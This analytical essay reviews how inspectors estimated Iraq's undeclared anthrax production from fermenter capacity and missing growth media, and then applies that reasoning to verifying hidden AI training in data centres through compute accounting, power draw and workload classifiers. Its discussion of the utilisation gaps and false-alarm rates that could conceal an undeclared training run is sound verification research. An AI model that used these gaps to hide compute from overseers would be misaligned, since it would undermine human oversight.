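Until July 1995 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on biological agents and denied producing any in bulk. Its main production plant, Al Hakam, stood in the desert about 60 kilometres from Baghdad, and Iraq presented it as a civilian facility. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, inspectors who first visited in September 1991 noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and a weak commercial case for the products. But samples from the equipment tested negative, and the plant had so little protection against leaks that the inspectors assumed nobody would grow dangerous microbes there. Iraq later said it had accepted a moderate risk. Inspectors also made several visits to a vaccine plant at Al Daura, in the suburbs of Baghdad, and concluded that it was legitimate, although Iraq had made botulinum toxin there in 1990.

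UNSCOM uncovered the programme by accounting for its inputs, after inspectors had walked through both plants without recognising what they were. The decisive evidence came from Iraq's suppliers, who told UNSCOM about sales of equipment and of large quantities of growth media, the nutrients that bacteria feed on, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials*. Documents showed that Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of media. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that Iraq had not shown a legitimate use for its purchases, so there was a high risk that it had used them to make biological agents, according to UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999). Iraq admitted bulk production on 1 July, and in August, after Hussein Kamal had left the country, it also admitted filling weapons.

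Iraq then declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax: 20 litres at a research site in 1989 and 8,425 litres at Al Hakam in 1990. It said it had made none in 1991, and that all the anthrax it had not put into weapons was destroyed at Al Hakam in July and August of that year. The plant's annual report for 1990 supported the figure of 8,425 litres, and UNMOVIC considered the report credible. Inspectors had no such report for 1989 or 1991.

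### The two ceilings

UNSCOM calculated how much anthrax Iraq could have made, once from its fermenters and once from its growth media.

| Basis of the ceiling | Total Iraq could have made | Total minus the declared 8,445 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Fermenters | 22,000–39,000 litres | about 13,600–30,600 litres |
| Unaccounted-for growth media | 15,000–25,000 litres | about 6,600–16,600 litres |

To calculate the fermenter ceiling, UNSCOM estimated how much equipment the programme had and multiplied that by the equipment's known capacity. This assumes that the fermenters were making anthrax whenever they could have been. Iraq said some had stood idle for long periods. UNSCOM pointed out that Iraq had also said it used its fermenters fully and gave priority to production after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. UNSCOM could not tell from the contradiction alone which statement was false.

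The media ceiling assumes that all the growth media Iraq could not account for went into undeclared production. UNMOVIC also gives UNSCOM's estimate of 6,000 to 16,000 litres for undeclared anthrax alone, so the range of 15,000 to 25,000 litres seems to include the anthrax Iraq had declared.

Since every batch needs both a fermenter and media, the lower ceiling limits how much Iraq could have produced. Using it roughly halves the most anthrax Iraq could have hidden, from about 30,000 litres to 16,000. It also makes it more believable that fermenters sat idle, because even if Iraq had turned all the missing media into anthrax, it would have made less than two-thirds of what the highest fermenter estimate allowed.

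The low end of the media range, 6,000 litres, still rests on the assumption that Iraq used the missing media to make anthrax, so it is not the least that Iraq must have hidden. The two ends of the range presumably differ only in how much media was missing and how much anthrax it would have yielded. If Iraq had really lost the media, as it said, the undeclared production could have been zero.

The top of the range is an upper limit only if UNSCOM knew about all of Iraq's growth media. UNMOVIC could not rule out further imports and was unsure how much Iraq had bought locally.

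### Two weeks in January 1991

In its March 2003 paper, UNMOVIC considered when Iraq could have made more anthrax. Annual reports for 1988 and 1990 appeared to confirm Iraq's account of its fermenters in those years. That left 1989 and the first half of January 1991, before the Gulf War began on 17 January. Iraq said that by then only one fermenter was running, making a harmless bacterium for use in tests.

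UNMOVIC doubted this because Iraq wanted far more anthrax than it said it had. Iraq said it had about 3,400 litres left after filling bombs and missile warheads. It was also planning 12 aircraft spray tanks, which together would have needed over 24,000 litres. The plan is good evidence of a motive to make more anthrax, but it does not show that Iraq did so, and Iraq said it had finished only four of the tanks.

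UNSCOM had also found traces of anthrax in two fermenters and a mobile storage tank at the Al Daura vaccine plant, where Iraq said it had made only botulinum toxin. The strain was consistent with the one in Iraq's weapons programme. The annual report for 1990 indicated that the plant had made no anthrax that year, so UNMOVIC thought the plant had probably made it between 1 and 15 January 1991. A senior Iraqi scientist confirmed that the plant's fermenters had been running in those weeks but could not say what was in them.

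Traces can show that a vessel once held anthrax, but not how much. To estimate the quantity, UNMOVIC again used production capacity. It calculated that the fermenters at Al Daura and Al Hakam together could have made about 7,000 litres in two weeks. This would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, one of the growth media, and Iraq had declared 167 kilograms of it lost or stolen. Neither the fermenter capacity nor the amount of missing yeast extract therefore ruled out an extra 7,000 litres.

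The yeast extract is weaker evidence than it looks because, as at a large plutonium plant, the amount that mattered was smaller than the error in the accounts. The 140 kilograms were only about 0.3 per cent of the 43 tonnes of media that Iraq had imported, and UNMOVIC could balance the total only to within a few per cent. One reason was that UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of about 1,400 kilograms of media without knowing exactly what they were. UNMOVIC thought that asking Iraq more questions about yeast extract would not make the balance more precise.

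Another reason UNMOVIC settled on 7,000 litres was that it had what it called credible information that Iraq's stock of biological agents at the time of the war was 7,000 litres larger than declared. It thought the extra was most likely all anthrax. The paper, which left out some sensitive information, did not identify the source.

The match between the two figures is less impressive than it seems, because UNMOVIC's capacity figure was a maximum. To make 7,000 litres in January 1991, Iraq would have had to run both plants at full capacity for two weeks when it was about to be bombed. The match would also be more convincing if the analysts had calculated the capacity before they saw the other figure, as the IAEA's enrichment specialist did in South Africa.

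### From production to a remaining stock

UNMOVIC then had to work out what had happened to the anthrax. Iraq said its bulk agent had stayed at Al Hakam throughout the war. UNMOVIC found this unconvincing, because Iraq had ordered its weapons plants to evacuate dangerous materials and essential assets by 15 January 1991. Al Hakam's staff had moved fermenters and growth media, and it would have been odd to leave the anthrax, which was more valuable and harder to replace.

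UNMOVIC also had credible information that Iraq had stored about 21,000 litres of agent far from Al Hakam, and estimated that about 10,000 litres of this was anthrax. That is close to the sum of the 3,400 litres Iraq said it had left and the additional 7,000.

The last step was to judge whether Iraq had destroyed the anthrax as it described. UN chemical weapons inspectors were in Iraq by early June 1991, a biological team could have arrived at Al Hakam at any time, and Iraq's staff were removing signs of the weapons programme from the plant. UNMOVIC therefore thought it improbable that they would have brought anthrax back there in July to destroy it. It concluded that the destruction very probably never happened, and that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived and "may still exist".

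This last inference does not follow from the evidence. UNMOVIC had good reasons to think that Iraq had not destroyed its anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991, but Iraq could have destroyed it somewhere else or at another time. UNMOVIC allowed for this when it asked Iraq for proof of any destruction later than declared. In estimating the remaining stock from production, UNMOVIC had rejected Iraq's figure for destruction and, in effect, replaced it with zero.

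### Half as much, or fifteen times as much

UNSCOM also assessed how much Iraq could have made of its other biological agents, with very uneven results.

| Agent | Iraq's declaration | What UNSCOM thought Iraq could have made |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 8,445 litres | 1.8 to 3 times as much, judging by growth media |
| Botulinum toxin | about 19,000 litres | At least twice as much |
| *Clostridium perfringens*, which causes gas gangrene | 340 litres | Up to 15 times as much |
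| Aflatoxin, a poison from mould | 2,200–2,390 litres | About half as much |

The factor of 15 for *Clostridium perfringens* is so large partly because Iraq had declared only 340 litres. Fifteen times that is 5,100 litres, far less than the 16,000 litres of anthrax that might have been missing. The factor was also an upper limit based on growth media alone. UNMOVIC estimated that spare fermenter time would have allowed only about 1,000 more litres, for a total of about four times the declaration.

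For botulinum toxin, Iraq's fermenter capacity implied a higher limit on undeclared production than its missing growth media did. UNMOVIC calculated that the fermenters could have made another 7,000 litres, but thought that too little media was missing for Iraq to have made a significant undeclared quantity. But elsewhere in the same paper, it wrote that Iraq had enough fermenter capacity and media to make far more than it declared.

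The ratios depend on how much Iraq declared, what kind of media it had lost and which ceiling the inspectors used, so they cannot be used to judge which declarations were the most dishonest. Adding up the extra quantities would also be wrong, because the agents shared fermenters. UNMOVIC described its fermenter estimates as maximum amounts that were "somewhat interchangeable".

Aflatoxin was the one agent that UNSCOM thought Iraq had over-declared. With the process and time Iraq described, it could have made only about half the declared amount at the declared concentration. The 1990 annual report recorded 2,200 litres, so UNMOVIC suggested that the liquid contained little aflatoxin. If so, the recorded volume and UNSCOM's objection could both have been right. The aflatoxin result offers some reassurance about the method, because it shows that the method did not always produce evidence of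 hidden production.

*Biological Warfare*, a chapter of the American-led investigation's 2004 report, notes that if Iraq had overstated its aflatoxin, some of the weapons it said contained aflatoxin might have held other agents.

### How a ceiling became a stockpile

Governments drew stronger conclusions from these figures before UNMOVIC finished its paper. The British government wrote in its dossier of September 2002 that the unexplained growth media was enough to produce more than three times the anthrax Iraq had declared. UNSCOM estimated that it was enough for at most 16,000 litres, or 1.9 times the declared amount. The British may have had other evidence, or they may have confused the missing amount with the total, since 25,000 litres is about three times the 8,445 litres declared.

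In a public paper that October, the CIA presented UNSCOM's estimates of what Iraq could have produced as estimates of what it had produced. The CIA wrote that UNSCOM's experts had judged Iraq's declarations to be vastly understated, and had estimated that Iraq actually produced two to four times as much biological agent as it admitted. Those multiples were about right as a measure of what Iraq could have produced, since UNSCOM's ceilings for anthrax ranged from 1.8 to 4.6 times the declared amount. The paper also stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons at that time.

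UN inspectors were more careful, though their statements were also becoming stronger. On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council of strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some after the date on which it said the stock was destroyed. "It might still exist," he added, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the British inquiry into the war. Blix also reported that Iraq's latest declaration left out enough growth media to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages.

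The omitted media came to about 650 kilograms. In February Iraq acknowledged importing them and said it had included them in the quantity it had lost. The 5,000 litres were therefore another ceiling, based on an import that Iraq had disclosed in an earlier submission. Adding the 5,000 litres to UNSCOM's figures would have risked counting the same media twice.

On 5 February the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq could have produced 25,000 litres of anthrax and had not accounted for even a teaspoonful. He kept UNSCOM's wording, "could have", but also said there could be no doubt that Iraq had biological weapons. Listeners could easily have mistaken the 25,000 litres for the amount Iraq had.

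Iraq could have had 25,000 litres of anthrax in storage in 2003 only if it had turned all the missing growth media into anthrax, put none of that anthrax into the weapons it later destroyed, and lost or destroyed none of it in 12 years. UNSCOM had not confirmed any of these things.

Analysts based the claim that Iraq had biological weapons partly on growth media, but they also had reports that Iraq had built mobile production units. *Biological Warfare* found no evidence of such units, expressed severe doubts about the source's credibility, and concluded that two trailers captured in 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen. But an unexplained quantity of anthrax probably made the reports easier to believe, and the reports in turn made it easier to believe that the anthrax still existed.

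### What the Iraq Survey Group found

In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group (ISG) concluded that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres of anthrax. The evidence is in *Bulk BW Agents*, the ISG's annex on Iraq's biological warfare (BW) agents.

One former member of the programme told the group that Iraq had made much more anthrax between 1989 and early 1991 than it declared. Another Iraqi said that Al Hakam had continued production until the day before the war, and that the Al Daura plant had also made anthrax. A manager at Al Daura remembered that Iraq's military industry organisation had taken over part of the plant from July 1990 to July 1991, and that this part had smelled of growth media two or three times a week. Iraq had declared that production there took place only in November and December 1990.

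The first witness also said that the programme had made the undeclared anthrax using about 550 kilograms of peptone that Iraq had declared lost. UNMOVIC had based its calculation on a different medium, yeast extract. If the witness was right, UNMOVIC had correctly suspected that "lost" media had gone into anthrax, but may have based its calculation on the wrong medium.

His account would also affect the estimate for *Clostridium perfringens*. UNSCOM had based its factor of 15 on missing media for that agent, and UNMOVIC was worried that the missing peptone could have been used to grow it. Peptone used for anthrax could not also have been used for *Clostridium perfringens*, so confirming the suspicion about anthrax would weaken the one about *Clostridium perfringens*.

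All this supports UNMOVIC's view of production but does not prove it. ISG tried repeatedly to confirm the account of the peptone but found no further information or physical evidence, and it gave no precise figure for the undeclared anthrax. It also cited UNSCOM's traces from Al Daura, which had already been part of UNMOVIC's case, so the two investigations were not completely independent.

#### Where the anthrax went

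Iraq had lied about the destruction of its anthrax, as UNMOVIC had suspected. A scientist told ISG that Iraq had destroyed three tonnes at a firing range at Al Aziziyah, south-east of Baghdad. An assistant to Rihab Taha, who ran the bacterial weapons work, had emptied an unknown number of tanks in the desert near An Nibai in July 1991. Staff had also moved some anthrax to Radwaniyah, on the edge of Baghdad, and later dumped it within sight of a presidential palace. Iraq never declared that disposal.

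Other witnesses said that Al Hakam's staff had dumped anthrax at the plant itself in the summer of 1991, which UNMOVIC had thought very unlikely. In 1996 UNSCOM found raised levels of anthrax spores in soil from the dump, which supported the witnesses' account. However, UNMOVIC noted that nobody could work out from the remaining evidence how much agent Iraq had destroyed.

These accounts still do not give a complete balance. Although the investigators had everyone's testimony and free access to the country, *Biological Warfare* lists several quantities they did not know with confidence: how much of each agent each plant had made, how much had gone into weapons, how many weapons Iraq had filled with each agent, and how much bulk agent it had destroyed.

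The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agent in 1991 and 1992, although it could not document complete destruction. It saw "only a very small chance" that Iraq had kept any undeclared anthrax until 2003. UNMOVIC later wrote that there was some evidence that Iraq had produced more than it declared, but that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991.

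A private letter supports this conclusion. Soon after Hussein Kamal left Iraq in August 1995, Husam Amin, the head of the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, wrote to Saddam Hussein's son Qusay to warn him what Kamal might reveal. Amin listed several matters that Iraq had kept from the UN, including its work on filling weapons with biological agents, but he did not mention any chemical or biological weapons that Iraq still had. He may not have known everything, but he had no obvious reason to mislead Qusay, so the letter is better evidence than any of Iraq's declarations.

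#### Items still missing

The investigators could not account for 22 of the programme's 47 mobile tanks for storing and moving agent, according to *Biological Warfare*. A participant in the destruction at Al Aziziyah said he had reported three tanks of anthrax destroyed, but the range's log book recorded only two. Mahmud Bilal, the official in charge of destroying the weapons, said Iraqi excavators had found parts of the third tank shortly before the 2003 invasion, but other people at the excavation did not confirm this.

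Bilal also gave a possible explanation for some of the missing bombs. Iraq had declared that it filled 157 bombs with biological agents and destroyed them all, but by March 2003 UN inspectors had verified only 128. Bilal told the investigators that the real number was 133 or 134, and that the figure of 157 came from an officer's inaccurate diary. If he was right, most of the missing bombs never existed and were an error in Iraq's records, much as some of the missing American plutonium may have been an error in calculating what reactors produced.

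### Why production was easier to estimate than stocks

Later witnesses supported UNMOVIC's arguments that Iraq made more anthrax than it declared, continued production into January 1991, used the vaccine plant in that production and moved bulk agent away from Al Hakam. However, UNMOVIC was probably wrong to presume that 10,000 litres had escaped destruction.

To make 7,000 litres of anthrax, Iraq needed fermenters, growth media and time, and inspectors could estimate the maximum it had of each. Destroying the anthrax required only a few people and a truck, so inspectors had no scarce input from which to calculate an upper limit on how much Iraq had destroyed. If Iraq's records were missing or false, the amount destroyed could have been anything from nothing to the entire stock.

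UNSCOM avoided this difficulty in its 1995 investigation. It had also reasoned from missing growth media, but it concluded that Iraq had probably made biological agents, which it could do without knowing whether any were left.

### The inspectors' defence

UN inspectors could reply that Blix and UNMOVIC had said only that the anthrax might exist. On 14 February 2003, Blix told the Security Council that one must not jump to the conclusion that 1,000 tonnes of missing chemical agent existed, though he did not exclude the possibility. The same caution applied to the anthrax.

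The inspectors also had a legal reason to put the burden of proof on Iraq. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disclose its weapons fully and the inspectors to verify what it disclosed. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM objected that reversing the burden would create a high risk of serious error, because Iraq controlled the most important information. Putting the burden on the state is a sound rule for deciding whether it has complied, but not for estimating how likely it is to have a weapon. UNMOVIC's phrase "strong presumption" could easily be read as such an estimate.

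In its lessons from the inspections, UNMOVIC later wrote that Iraq had been trying to prove a negative, which was "in many cases" a "mission impossible", and that demanding such proof leads to unending inspections. It also blamed Iraq's false statements in the early years for making it almost impossible to convince anyone later that nothing more remained.

Iraq's scientists had kept up one of those false statements to the end. They told the investigators that they had been too frightened to tell the regime they had dumped anthrax near one of its main palaces. *Biological Warfare* reports that they also thought correcting the story would complicate matters with the UN and make no difference to the material balance. They were probably right about the balance, because nobody could have measured what they had dumped. But UNMOVIC had inferred that the anthrax still existed, largely because Iraq's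 account of destroying it at Al Hakam was so implausible. A truthful account of the dumping at Radwaniyah would have given the inspectors another explanation of what had happened to it.

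## Estimating hidden training in declared AI data centres

In Iraq, inspectors used the number of fermenters and the time available to estimate how much anthrax two plants could have made. If inspectors know where a data centre is, how many AI chips it holds and what work its operator says the chips did, they could similarly estimate how much more training the chips could have done. Chips outside declared data centres need a different kind of estimate.

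The basic formula needs only new names:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds available × utilisation

In a data centre, chips correspond to machines and their peak speed to rated output. Output is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Utilisation again covers both idle time and slow running. Inspectors can also meter electricity, as analysts once tried to do remotely for the Urals.

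A data centre is also a very flexible dual-use facility, because the same chips can train a model, run a finished model for its users (inference) or simulate the weather. Inspectors cannot weigh or sample these computations afterwards.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator could show that it had hidden nothing. The operator would keep a registry of what its chips did, let inspectors check it, and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting and describes three ways to do it. Inspectors can compare the hours the chips ran with the hours the declared work needed, estimate total operations from the chips' power draw, or check whether each chip's power draw fits the declared work.

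### 100,000 chips for 90 days

In July 2024 the AI company xAI had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one cluster in Memphis, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each H100 can do close to 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers. Over 90 days, the peak for a cluster of that size is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 = 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

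If inspectors assume 50 per cent utilisation, the ceiling is 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator declares 3.1 × 10²⁶, which leaves a gap of about 8 × 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model has to notify the Commission and assess the risks. The gap is nearly eight times that threshold.

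The assumed utilisation could account for the whole gap. The declared figure is what the cluster would do at 40 per cent utilisation, so an honest operator running at 40 per cent would leave the same gap as a dishonest one that ran at 50 per cent and hid the difference. The gap could also consist of thousands of small experiments rather than a few large runs.

A single run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use 1.3 per cent of the cluster's peak capacity over the 90 days. At 50 per cent utilisation, it would occupy all the chips for a little over two days. To exclude such a run, inspectors would have to know the average utilisation over the period to within 1.3 percentage points. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting it and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the standard deviation of their estimate could be no more than 10²⁵ ÷ 3.29, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 0.4 percentage points of utilisation,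 or 1 per cent of the declared amount. Ordinary conditions can cause errors of that size. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

As with plutonium plants, the required accuracy depends on the size of the facility.

| Chips | Peak over 90 days | Share of the peak needed for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | More than all of it |
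| 10,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13% |
| 100,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.13% |

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 2,600 chips at 50 per cent utilisation. Inspectors can clear a smaller cluster by counting its chips, without examining what it computed.

A higher threshold would also help, because an estimate that is almost useless for checking a low threshold can be good enough for a higher one. The ceiling for the 100,000-chip cluster leaves room for 8 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP, so it excludes a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, provided that 50 per cent is the most the chips could have achieved. The United States used 10²⁶ as a reporting threshold in an executive order that it revoked in January 2025.

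### What counts as an operation

To compare the ceiling with a declaration, inspectors and operators have to count the same operations. For most language models, Erben and colleagues recommend a simple formula:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token (a short piece of text). Running a token through the model (the forward pass) takes about two operations per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more.

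The chips may do more than six. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing or fetching them can be slower than calculating them again. An operator that repeats the whole forward pass does eight operations per parameter instead of six. This gives two measures of utilisation:

MFU = the model's own operations per second ÷ peak operations per second

HFU = all operations done per second ÷ peak operations per second

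Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) leaves out the repeated operations, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes them. When training repeats the whole forward pass, HFU is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33, times MFU, so chips with an MFU of 45 per cent have an HFU of 60 per cent.

Monitoring software often reports a third figure, GPU utilisation, which can be high even when MFU is low. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains, this happens when the chip spends much of its time moving data to and from memory. An operator could truthfully report that its chips were busy 95 per cent of the time, even if they performed operations at only 20 per cent of their peak rate.

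A chip also has several peak speeds, because it works faster with shorter, less precise numbers. One Nvidia chip listed in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has a peak of 504 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 1,008 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 2,015 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The choice of peak can halve or double the reported utilisation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that training the DeepSeek-V3 model with 8-bit numbers reached 368 trillion operations a second on each H100, which is about 37 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak but 18 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

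Manufacturers' figures can throw an estimate off by another factor of two. Nvidia advertises 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second for a system of 72 of its GB200 chips, but this applies only to sparse calculations, in which half the numbers are zero. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses half that figure, the peak for ordinary dense calculations. It also divides by the 16-bit peak when a model trains with 4-bit numbers, so its MFU measures how fast training went rather than how fully the 4-bit circuits were used. An inspector who did not know this could easily use the result in the wrong formula.

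For the 100,000-chip cluster, a ceiling based on the 8-bit peak would be 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation, twice the earlier ceiling. If inspectors do not know which format a chip used, they should assume the fastest one it could have used for training. Erben and colleagues give similar advice for chips that run several jobs in different formats at once, and accept that this may overstate the total.

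### Chip-hours the declared work explains

The simplest form of compute accounting asks how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

Inspectors subtract the chip-hours needed for the declared work from the chip-hours actually used, which they can count with electricity meters on the servers. They can check the declared number of operations by comparing it with the model's design and re-running parts of the work. They have to estimate model FLOP utilisation (MFU) themselves, and Baker and colleagues advise using a high figure.

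The 100,000 chips ran for 216 million chip-hours. The table shows how much of that time the declared 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would explain.

| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | Training possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 215 million | 1 million | 0.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 172 million | 44 million | 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60% | 144 million | 72 million | 15.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

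Inspectors are less likely to miss undeclared training if they assume a high MFU. If they assumed 40 per cent but the operator achieved 50, the operator could have done nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training with almost no chip-hours left unexplained. But if an honest operator achieved 40 per cent, assuming 60 would make a third of its chip-hours look suspicious.

Honest operators' MFU varies widely. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training commonly reached about 50 per cent, and Erben and colleagues gave a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent. On newer chips, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for pre-training, the main phase of training, once it was running steadily. The average over the whole run was 18 per cent because the chips had to warm up again after each restart. At 18 per cent, the 100,000-chip cluster would do 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors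 assumed 50 per cent, their estimate would exceed a completely accurate declaration by 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times the EU threshold.

Other kinds of work can be far less efficient. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) gives an MFU of 1.43 per cent for training a video recommendation model, which consists mostly of large lookup tables that need little arithmetic. If inspectors assumed 50 per cent, as they might for a language model, the declared operations would account for only 3 per cent of the chip-hours. To avoid this error, they would need to know that the chips were training a recommendation model.

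Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is harder to account for. Some chips generate the attempts, called rollouts, while others use them to update the model and often have to wait for them. *ThunderSync* (2026) calculates MFU for the updating chips alone, counting their waiting time but not the operations in the rollouts. If these chips have an MFU of 40 per cent while working but wait half the time, their MFU by this measure is 20 per cent. Inspectors could not apply that figure to the whole cluster. They would need separate figures for the chips that generate rollouts, whose work is inference even though it is part of training.

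Inference has no single typical utilisation either. Reading a user's prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, but generating an answer depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Operators may also accept lower throughput to give users faster answers. Baker and colleagues put AI chip utilisation at between less than 1 per cent and about 90 per cent, depending on the work, hardware and software.

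Inspectors can reduce false suspicion by assuming the best MFU anyone has achieved for similar work on similar chips, instead of a deliberately extreme figure. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping the operator reach the assumed MFU, perhaps with compensation. This might suit an operator that wants to save money, but it would pass technical knowledge to a competitor or a rival state.

Even with an exact MFU, an inspector would overestimate hidden training if the declaration left out ordinary work. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies reporting a model's training compute exclude abandoned experiments, because these did not contribute directly to the finished model. That may be reasonable for deciding which models to regulate, but an inspector who treated the reported figure as all the data centre's work would count every abandoned experiment as hidden training. The declaration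 therefore has to cover everything the chips did, including inference. Companies probably have the records to do this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that leading AI companies are likely to track their compute meticulously to control costs, and that it is harder to sort it into categories such as pre-training, experiments and internal use of AI agents.

### Operations estimated from power

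Inspectors could avoid guessing MFU by estimating the total number of operations from the energy the chips used:

total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

operations explained = declared model operations × HFU ÷ MFU

The ratio of HFU to MFU accounts for operations that the chips repeated. The safest value for inspectors is 1, which assumes no repetition. This is normally correct for inference, but it can be unfair to the operator for training. If the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster had repeated the whole forward pass, its chips would have done 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations for a declared 3.1 × 10²⁶. Inspectors who used a ratio of 1 would find about 10²⁶ operations unexplained, even though the operator's declaration was honest. They could agree a maximum ratio with the operator, but a low maximum would make training less efficient.

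The energy needed per operation is also uncertain, as it was for the Soviet diffusion plants. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured it on Nvidia A100 chips as they multiplied large tables of numbers. The energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a factor of about 25. Most of the spread came from differences in number format. With 16-bit numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers cause more of the chip's transistors to switch than others.

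Suppose inspectors know that an A100 worked with 16-bit numbers throughout and drew an average of 250 watts. Dividing that power by the two figures for energy per operation gives between 114 and 227 trillion operations a second, or 37 to 73 per cent of the chip's peak. A perfect electricity meter would not narrow this range. The inspectors might have guessed before the measurement that utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent, so they learn little from the power reading.

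Kimpson and colleagues also calculated the maximum amount of undeclared work that a power reading might not rule out. They expressed it as a share of the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared format.

| What the inspectors know or can assume | Work they cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| Power used, and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy the declared work should need, from re-running it | 0.34 |
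| Also that any undeclared work needs at least as much energy as two measured language model components | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip never drew as little as a cold, unused one | 0.059 |

The figure of 1.16 is above 1 because undeclared work might use a faster number format than the declared work. It is a worst case that combines the least favourable value of every unknown, and Kimpson and colleagues did not show that a chip could reach all these values at once. The lower figures require information that inspectors may not have. The figure of 0.34, for example, requires the chip's clock speed, which inspectors cannot yet measure independently.

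Even the lowest figure would be too high for the cluster example. If 0.059 applied to all 100,000 chips, inspectors could not exclude 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the EU threshold. The real figure for a data centre could be higher or lower, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips of one model and used the chips' built-in energy counters, whereas an outside meter would also measure the energy used by cooling and lost in power conversion. They regard extending their work from one chip to a whole facility as an open problem.

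### Telling training from inference

Power readings are more useful for recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. This is the basis of the third form of compute accounting:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the physical signature of a verified workload

The signature might be a pattern of power use or of data moving in and out of the data centre. Inspectors need to know what the declared work looks like on the operator's hardware, but not MFU or the energy per operation, because they do not have to convert the signature into a number of operations.

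In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for previously unseen models. Training was particularly easy to recognise by the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters, which does not happen in inference.

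A current probe on every chip would be expensive, but chips already report their own power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used these readings, taken about once a second, to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy when operators were honest. They worked from more than 1,400 labelled records, totalling over 100 hours. The readings come through the operator's own software, so inspectors would want another way to confirm them.

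These accuracies are high for a laboratory test but may be too low for a large data centre. If a classifier were wrong about 3 per cent of 100,000 chips, it would misclassify 3,000, which is more than the 2,600 needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The comparison is rough, because a real data centre has a different mix of work from the test. Repeated readings would correct random mistakes, but if a program that does no training resembles training, the classifier could misclassify it every time.

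A single power meter for the whole building would be easier to install. Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimated detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates for simulated data centres. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then all exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. The program used by Kimpson, Baker and Graham can follow this pattern even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down.

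In the simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had not tried to disguise, using five minutes of readings and with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so this rate would produce about three false alarms daily. Other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the program. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and chose some details of the simulated inference themselves.

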